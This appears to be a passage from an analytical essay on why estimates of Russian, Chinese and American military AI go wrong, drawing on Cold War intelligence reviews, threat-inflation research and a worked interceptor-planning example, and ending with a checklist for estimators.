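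Nobody can say whether Russia met the target, because "combat power" has no agreed measure. According to Russia's own figures, drones carry out far more than 30 percent of its fire missions. But most of its drones still have a human pilot, and the share of its tanks, artillery and infantry vehicles that are robotic is far below 30 percent. If the target meant replacing soldiers with autonomous machines across the army, Russia missed it by a wide margin.

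The Uran-9, an armed ground robot the size of a small tank, shows how far Russia was from that goal. Russia tried it in Syria in 2018. An earlier Chatham House study reports that the robot repeatedly lost communication and could not fire effectively on the move. Russian military researchers reported that operators could control it over only 300 to 500 metres in built-up areas, instead of the several kilometres its makers had promised. Some analysts concluded that such robots would be useful mainly for reconnaissance. The United States had similar trouble, and several of its ground-robot programmes never got beyond testing.

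Russia failed with the Uran-9, but not with robots in general. The Chatham House study's forecasts varied in accuracy. It reported that the Okhotnik, a large stealthy combat drone, could reach Russian forces in 2024, but the drone was still a prototype that October, when a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukraine, apparently after its operators lost control. The study also cited analysts who expected Russian developers to concentrate on smaller, cheaper and more autonomous drones, which is largely what happened with the Molniya and the V2U.

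The study's general warning against discounting Russia also proved sound. It noted that Russia was more willing than the United States to test unfinished systems in combat, and that even failed trials could supply data for the next design. Forecasters who judged Russia by its most ambitious robots misjudged what it would be able to do with simple ones.

Some American claims about China in 2021 were more sweeping. Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the *Financial Times* that the United States had no "fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years and that the outcome was "already a done deal". His forecast can't be checked until the late 2030s, but he was wrong that the race was already over. Five years later, the United States still leads in models and computing power, and its forces have used AI targeting on a large scale in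 Iran.

Some of the reassuring answers to such claims have not held up either. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned against panic over an "AI gap" by citing American leads in chips, influential research and talent. The lead in chips is still enormous, but the lead in the most-cited research is now narrow. The article also noted that more than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in America intended to stay. That was true of the students already there, but the figure did not indicate that more young researchers would build their careers in China.

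DeepSeek's R1 model exposed a large underestimate of Chinese AI in January 2025. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. R1 performed about as well on many reasoning tests as OpenAI's o1, first previewed only four months earlier. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

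That reaction was partly an overestimate. Many people believed that DeepSeek had built its technology for less than $6 million and that leading AI companies might no longer need so many chips. But the company had said that this figure covered only the final training run of an earlier model, V3, not earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier with limited hardware, but China was still short of chips.

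### Are overestimates more common?

Famous cases can't show how accurate past estimates were, because people remember the errors that caused a scandal or a disaster. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of overconfidence among national security officials, explains why individual outcomes are also poor evidence. If a general gives an army a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and it loses, the general may have been wrong or unlucky. Researchers can judge such forecasts only by collecting many of them and checking whether about 70 percent came true.

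The bomber and missile gaps were overestimates, but less famous errors went in both directions. Garthoff lists errors about Soviet forces in the 1950s that never became public disputes. Four were mainly underestimates, including the number of medium bombers and the production of uranium for weapons. Another four were overestimates, including the growth of the submarine fleet and a force of aircraft carriers. Military manpower is on both lists because the American estimate stayed between 4 and 4.5 million while the true number rose to nearly 6 million in 1952–53 and later fell to 3.6 million.

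The best evidence of systematic overestimation is a 1989 CIA review that Garthoff reproduces. It found that every National Intelligence Estimate published from 1974 to 1986 overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. In 1975, for example, the agencies expected it to replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers within ten years, but it replaced less than 60 percent.

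The review also compared the predicted and actual dates on which 17 weapon systems entered service. The agencies had predicted six dates accurately, ten too early and one too late. If early and late errors were equally likely, there would be less than a 1 percent chance of at least ten of the eleven wrong dates being too early. That calculation assumes the forecasts were independent, but they were not, because the same agencies made them with similar assumptions. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a one-sided result.

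An accurate overall forecast can also hide errors. From 1970 to 1977, the number of Soviet warheads fell between the agencies' low and high projections. The review found that in the mid-1970s this was partly luck. The agencies expected new missiles to arrive faster than they did but assumed each submarine missile would carry about half as many warheads as it did, and the two mistakes cancelled out. From 1978 to 1985, even their lowest projections were too high.

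Studies suggest that intelligence agencies have underestimated nuclear weapons programmes more often than they have overestimated them. Alex Bollfrass, writing in Good Authority in 2018, compared American, British and German intelligence estimates with what later became known. American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. The false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 were a major exception.

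Bollfrass also found that estimates were less accurate for larger and more complex programmes, and for those that relied heavily on imports. Analysts underestimated Pakistan's programme, for example, even though British and American intelligence were watching its main supplier. Estimates of military AI in both China and Russia therefore call for caution, because China's effort is large and complex and Russia's depends on imported parts that pass through many traders.

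Other research supports Bollfrass's high accuracy rate more than his ratio of errors. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy was very poor in the late 1950s but much better in the 1960s because the agencies learned from their early failures. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes an American record of overestimating some nuclear programmes and underestimating others.

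The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The CIA review tested forecasts, up to ten years ahead, about the Soviet Union, which American satellites watched constantly. Analysts could see new Soviet weapons coming and assumed they would arrive on schedule. Bollfrass studied progress in programmes that governments often hid, so analysts could easily miss a laboratory or a shipment. People may tend to expect too much from visible projects and too little from hidden ones, but neither study tested this directly.

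The Cato essay makes the much broader claim that the United States has inflated every threat it came to accept as significant in recent decades. Its examples of communism and terrorism are serious, but it covers only threats that people had already accepted. This leaves out dangers they ignored or noticed too late, such as the Soviet bomb or Japanese air power. Choosing cases this way will turn up many overestimates even if underestimates are just as common.

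No comparable study has scored a large set of forecasts about military AI, but both kinds of evidence could apply to it. A Chinese drone swarm shown at a parade resembles a Soviet missile that satellites had already spotted, so analysts may expect it to enter service sooner than it will. Targeting software on a closed military network is more like a hidden nuclear programme. Researchers could start scoring claims about both now, but only if each claim includes a date and a measure of success. The forecast about Russia's robots had a date but no usable measure, and Chaillan's "done deal" claim had neither.

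## Why do estimates go wrong, and in which direction?

The pressures that raise estimates of military AI act mostly on systems that somebody has announced or displayed, while those that lower estimates act mostly on cheap or hidden weapons. Because they affect different systems, they don't cancel out, and the same analyst can overrate a Chinese drone swarm and underrate a Russian plywood drone.

### Who gains from a high estimate?

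Threat inflation need not involve lying, according to a Cato Institute chapter on American politics. Someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories from the Canadian Rockies describes a real danger but leaves out how unlikely it is there.

The Cato chapter attributes such errors more to incentives than to the poor intelligence or faulty reasoning that many scholars blame. Military spending brings large benefits to a few organisations and costs each taxpayer very little. The organisations therefore have good reason to study and publicise dangers, while taxpayers have little reason to check what they hear. Checking is also difficult because few people outside government can watch foreign missiles. On this theory, fear of a threat also outlasts the threat, because the organisations that grew in response to it still need money.

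Rival organisations can correct one another's estimates. If an army exaggerates a danger to get more soldiers, the air force may object in order to protect its own budget. This check is probably weak for AI, because every service wants AI and none has an obvious reason to play down China's AI.

General James Rainey, who led the US Army's modernisation command, said in 2024 that the changes under way were as significant as the nuclear arms race and "potentially, even the Industrial Revolution". Herbert Lin, who quotes several such statements in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, finds it hard to tell whether they are sober analysis or bureaucratic positioning. Companies have similar motives. Lin describes new defence firms that develop products with private money before the Pentagon orders them, so they need buyers who feel some urgency. AI companies can gain from government contracts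 and from rules that hold back foreign competitors. Anthropic, for example, published its tests of a Chinese model in a document that also argued for protecting democracies' lead in chips. Think tanks need donors and usually have a policy to promote.

People with such interests can still be sincere. Lin cites research on motivated reasoning, in which people ask "Can I believe this?" about welcome evidence and "Must I believe this?" about unwelcome evidence. Interests can also lower an estimate. Dong describes a Chinese commentator's complaint that the West exaggerates the PLA's strength when it wants military funding and belittles the PLA when it wants to reassure allies. The commentator was defending the PLA, but a defence ministry can easily have both motives.

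In his 2022 Quincy Institute paper on threat inflation, Michael Swaine adds some psychological causes. Experts who can easily imagine how a war might start tend to overestimate its likelihood, and leaders tend to believe hawkish advisers over dovish ones. People also commonly look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs, but he admits that this habit can push an estimate either way.

### What makes estimates too high

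Money, patents and satellites are much easier to count than results. China's fleet of reconnaissance satellites more than tripled between 2018 and 2024, but that doesn't mean the PLA's software became three times better at finding American warships. The engineer Missy Cummings wrote in an essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' 2020 collection, *Policy Roundtable*, that people judge who has the most advanced AI largely by who spends the most on it.

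Plans and tenders contain dates and technical details, which makes them look like evidence that what they describe already exists. In *The International Environment and Threat Backdrop*, O'Hanlon (2023) points out that Beijing constantly issues five-year and ten-year plans. One from 2015 called for China to lead in ten high-tech sectors, including robotics, by 2025. He thinks Xi Jinping's order to modernise the PLA by 2027 may be mostly an exhortation, since no military ever finishes modernising. A 2026 article in The Cipher Brief moves from Beijing's national AI strategy to the claim that China is "deploying autonomous drone programs at speed", without naming a system or giving a number.

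A company that demonstrates its own product chooses the weather, the target and which recording to show. Viewers tend to overlook what they weren't shown. For example, anyone who took Kronshtadt's 2021 presentation at face value would have credited Russia with a swarm that never advanced beyond a mock-up.

Cummings argues that AI ability is unusually easy to fake. A navy that claims to have a new ship must send it to sea, where other countries can photograph it. Software is much harder to check, because people may be doing its work out of sight. She mentions companies whose appointment-booking chatbots were really people, and call-centre staff who did supposedly automatic transcription. A state could do the same, and its rivals might then spend heavily to match an ability that doesn't exist. She therefore wants governments to learn to detect false claims while they develop their own AI.

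Cummings gives no proven case of a state doing this, and some of her account of the technology is out of date. Her point that such claims are hard to check is still sound, especially for software that no enemy can capture. Russia could not pretend for long that its drones steer themselves, because Ukraine takes the wreckage apart. The PLA could stage a swarm at a parade, or show a decision-support system on a screen, with much less risk of exposure.

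Analysts also tend to know far more about their own country's failures than about a rival's. In one test that Lin describes, the US military trained software to recognise missiles using pictures of a single missile taken at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly overhead, it worked only about 25 percent of the time, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. In another test, a squad of US marines got past a recognition system by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree and turning somersaults. The PLA wants software for the same kind of work but doesn't publish its test results. An American official who compares these failures with a Chinese specification will probably conclude that China is ahead, even if the Chinese software fails in the same way.

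The Cipher Brief's article also shows how civilian AI can be mistaken for military strength. It argues that a lead of a few months in AI models means little to armed forces because they need years to absorb the technology, yet it also says that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow". By the article's own reasoning, the PLA would need years too. Its one specific example of the PLA using DeepSeek is in military healthcare, which is very weak evidence about targeting. The Communist Party may be able to direct companies more easily than Washington can, but they cannot supply combat data that nobody has collected.

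### When should a planner assume more than the expected number?

Suppose an analyst expects an enemy to launch 1,000 drones in one night but isn't sure. A planner has to decide how many interceptors to buy, and each interceptor can stop one drone. Every drone without an interceptor causes the defender a loss of *a*, and every unused interceptor wastes *b*.

One more interceptor saves *a* if the attack turns out to be larger than the stock, and wastes *b* if it doesn't. The planner should keep buying until the expected saving equals the expected waste. If *p* is the chance that the stock is large enough, this happens when

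(1 − *p*) × *a* = *p* × *b*, which gives *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* is four times *b*, then *p* is 4/5, so the planner should buy enough interceptors to have an 80 percent chance of meeting the whole attack. If the forecast follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 1,000 drones and a standard deviation of 300, the 80 percent point is 0.84 standard deviations above the average. That is 1,000 + 0.84 × 300, or about 1,250 drones. The table shows how the answer changes with the two costs for the same forecast.

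| Cost of a missing interceptor compared with a spare one | Chance of having enough | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as much | 20% | about 750 |
| The same | 50% | 1,000 |
| Four times as much | 80% | about 1,250 |
| Ten times as much | 91% | about 1,400 |

Planning for 1,250 drones is sensible if a shortage is four times as bad as a surplus, but quoting 1,250 as the number of drones the enemy will probably launch inflates the threat.

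The error can also grow as a figure passes from one office to another. If a defence ministry mistakes 1,250 for the expected number and adds the same margin, it gets about 1,500. If a third office does the same, it gets about 1,760. Each office believes it has an 80 percent chance of buying enough, but under the original forecast the chance of an attack larger than 1,760 is about 0.6 percent.

Greater uncertainty also raises the planning figure. If the standard deviation were 600 instead of 300, the planner would need about 1,500 interceptors, although the analyst would still expect 1,000 drones. A rival that becomes more secretive can therefore raise a planning figure without building anything. The planner is right to respond, but the public may wrongly conclude that the rival's forces have grown.

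A worst case is harder to use than a planning figure like this because it often has no probability attached. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay about AI in general, states its assumption in the title. When an estimator builds the same assumption into a forecast without saying so, readers cannot tell how much of the number comes from caution.

### What makes estimates too low

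Sanctions can make a part more expensive, or delay it, without keeping it out of a weapon. Ukraine has found Nvidia computers in the V2U and in the self-targeting Molniya, for example. Officials who impose sanctions want them to work, and can easily assume that a rival no longer has a part because nobody may legally sell it. A forecaster who expects sanctions to work should therefore say whether they will raise the part's price, delay it or keep it out of weapons, and by when.

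People who look down on a rival's engineers don't expect the rival to answer their inventions. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that could each send warheads to separate targets. Lin writes that American policymakers expected their lead in making warheads smaller to last a generation. The Soviet Union soon built such missiles too, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. Lin calls the belief that one new weapon will bring a permanent advantage "the fallacy of the last move". In military AI, people who thought the Russian army was technically backward had little reason to expect it to mass-produce a foam and plywood drone with terminal guidance.

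Secrecy lowers an estimate when analysts count only what they can see. Treating the PLA's public AI contracts as its whole AI budget, for instance, would probably produce a figure that is far too low. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also runs AI models that outsiders cannot test. He thinks the gap with the United States may be "smaller or larger" than public comparisons suggest, and missing evidence supports that conclusion. Treating secrecy as proof of a hidden breakthrough would be as wrong as counting only what is visible.

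Old data is a particular problem with drones, because their software can change within months while a study may take a year or more to appear. Cummings wrote in 2020 that very few military systems in use relied on AI, and that weapons which recognise targets on their own seemed to have made little progress. That may have been fair then, but anyone using it now would miss most of what Russia and Ukraine have done since.

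Companies and researchers regularly publish rankings of frontier models, but nobody publishes a comparable ranking of drone software, so people may judge a country's AI weapons by its chatbots. This mistake lowers estimates of Russia, which has no frontier model but launches thousands of drones with terminal guidance every week. It tends to raise estimates of China, whose best models are close to the American ones. It can also make American weapons look better than they are. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors.

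### Do Americans overrate China's military?

Swaine thinks estimates often go wrong. He finds the Pentagon's annual reports on China mostly factual but objects to some of their language, such as "staggering amounts of new military hardware". He criticizes individual officials more harshly. In 2022 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that China and Russia could escalate a conflict to any level of violence "in any domain, worldwide". Swaine answers that China can reach the whole world with nuclear missiles and cyberattacks, but its conventional forces have nothing close to that reach.

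The Pentagon still uses vague language. Its December 2025 report describes the American homeland as "increasingly vulnerable", according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US 'increasingly vulnerable'* (2025). The phrase shows that vulnerability is rising but not by how much. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) more usefully summarises the same document as an account of simultaneous disruption and progress.

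Swaine's best-known example is the Pentagon's 2020 statement that China has the world's largest navy. That is true by number of ships, but O'Hanlon puts the American advantage in tonnage at about two to one, because American ships are typically bigger. The Heritage Foundation's *Conclusion* (2026), part of a yearly index of military strength, still cites the number of ships and rates China's military "formidable". Mastro, in *Strait of Emergency?*, rejects tonnage as well, because modern navies have moved to lighter ships. O'Hanlon gives the most sensible answer, which is that neither measure can predict who would win a battle. Drone counts have the same weakness, because they leave out range, software and crews.

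Swaine also lists a dozen limits on the PLA, including too few aircraft for in-flight refuelling and difficulty finding quiet American submarines. The list also includes training, which matters especially for sustained capability. A former US government analyst told him that new equipment is often arriving faster than the PLA can train crews to operate and maintain it.

Enough time has passed to check one of the claims Swaine disputes. In September 2020 a task force of the House Armed Services Committee reported an expert consensus that China "could" overtake the United States in military capability in as few as five years. Five and a half years later the Heritage Foundation, which does not play down the danger from China, wrote that China was still "closing the capability gap". The task force's claim was too alarming as a forecast, but the word "could" means nobody can strictly prove it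 wrong.

Swaine makes one large exception for the area near China's coast, where a war over Taiwan would take place. He writes that the PLA has at least rough parity with American and Japanese forces there and may have more of some kinds of ships and aircraft.

Some people worry more about complacency. Bradley Bowman of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argues in *We Should Not Underestimate China's Military Ambitions*, published in The Dispatch, that sceptics often compare the wrong things. For example, American pilots have far more practice flying from aircraft carriers, but Chinese missiles might force those carriers to stay more than 1,600 kilometres away. He adds that an army loses combat experience as veterans leave.

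Mastro makes a similar objection to historical comparisons. Two of her critics pointed out that China's navy now has less tonnage than the American fleet that took Okinawa in 1945. She replied that Japan then had more than six million people in its armed forces, whereas Taiwan has 88,000 and a reserve with little training. She thinks the United States would have won any war over Taiwan ten years earlier but could now lose in some scenarios.

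Bowman and Mastro wrote in 2021, before Swaine's paper, in answer to other sceptics. The former Biden administration officials Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi continued the argument in Foreign Affairs' *Why America Shouldn't Underestimate Chinese Power* (2025), warning that talk of Chinese decline had gone too far. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, Doshi says China has two to three times America's industrial capacity and roughly 500 times its shipbuilding capacity. These are inputs, which would matter more in a long war than in a short one.

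The two sides disagree less about the PLA than their language suggests. Swaine is mostly right about claims of Chinese power worldwide, and his critics are right that a worldwide comparison is a poor guide to a war near Taiwan. They also disagree about how harmful each kind of error is. Swaine writes that an exaggerated view of China can be "at least as much of a danger" as underestimating it. In the interceptor example, that would make *b* at least as large as *a*, which leaves no reason to add a margin. Bowman, who also warns against exaggeration, seems much more worried about being unprepared, so he and Swaine could accept the same forecast and still want very different armed forces.

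Neither side offers much evidence about AI. Swaine cites a study that treats intelligentized warfare as still emerging, and Bowman argues mainly from missiles and geography.

Each side's estimate also suits the policy it wants. Swaine helped write a strategy that would cut some American forces, especially ground troops, and save a significant amount of money, according to Kosiak (2023), who also helped write it. Eric Heginbotham and John Culver worked on it too. Heginbotham has since co-written one of the lower estimates of China's military budget, and Culver has co-written a study of the purges in the PLA. In an article for the Quincy Institute (2022), Swaine used his findings to argue against the strategist Elbridge Colby, who he says overestimates China's ability to take Taiwan.

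On the other side, Bowman wants "sufficient defense resources" to counter China, and Mastro wants American forces that could defeat an invasion of Taiwan. Doshi wants the United States and its allies to pool their industrial and military capacity, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*. O'Hanlon is harder to place, because he supports 80 to 90 percent of American policy on the Chinese threat but thinks the United States risks "overhyping" it.

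### How can an estimator do better?

Most of the errors described above have a fairly simple check.

- Write down what the system is supposed to do, by what date, and what evidence would show that the claim is false.
- Decide whether the system has been announced, demonstrated, used in combat or sustained, and name the best evidence for that stage.
- Compare plans with plans and test results with test results. If the rival's results are secret, say so instead of filling the gap with its plans.
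- Find out how long similar projects took before considering why this one might be faster. Lin notes that developers often ignore earlier delays and plan for the best case.
- Ask what a demonstration left out, such as jamming, decoys, bad weather or a person at the controls.
- Imagine that the same evidence came from your own side's contractor, and ask whether you would still believe it.
- Trace repeated claims to their origin. Five articles about one press release are one source.
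- Date the evidence, and recheck anything about drone software that is more than a few months old.
- Give the expected number, the range and the planning figure separately.

One example is the claim that China has AI swarms that find and attack targets together. The best public evidence for it is procurement requests and development contracts, and the claim includes no date, number of drones or test result. An estimator who applied these checks would write that the PLA is trying to buy such swarms and that nobody outside China has confirmed one in service. That wording is less dramatic, and it allows for a system that the PLA has kept secret.

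There is no direct evidence that these checks make estimates of military AI more accurate, because nobody has compared enough of those estimates with what happened. Earlier intelligence work gives some support for making such comparisons, since American assessments of other countries' nuclear plans improved after the agencies learned from their early failures.

Outside review has a less encouraging record. Lin recommends independent reviews of new American weapons and funding in stages, so that a project must show results before it gets more money. But the hard-line critics who made up Team B were also outside reviewers, and they were mostly wrong. Their errors are more a reason to choose reviewers carefully than a reason to do without them.

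An intelligence agency could test the checks by teaching them to a randomly chosen half of its analysts. It could then ask both groups for forecasts with specific dates about the same weapons, and compare the two groups' accuracy a year or two later.
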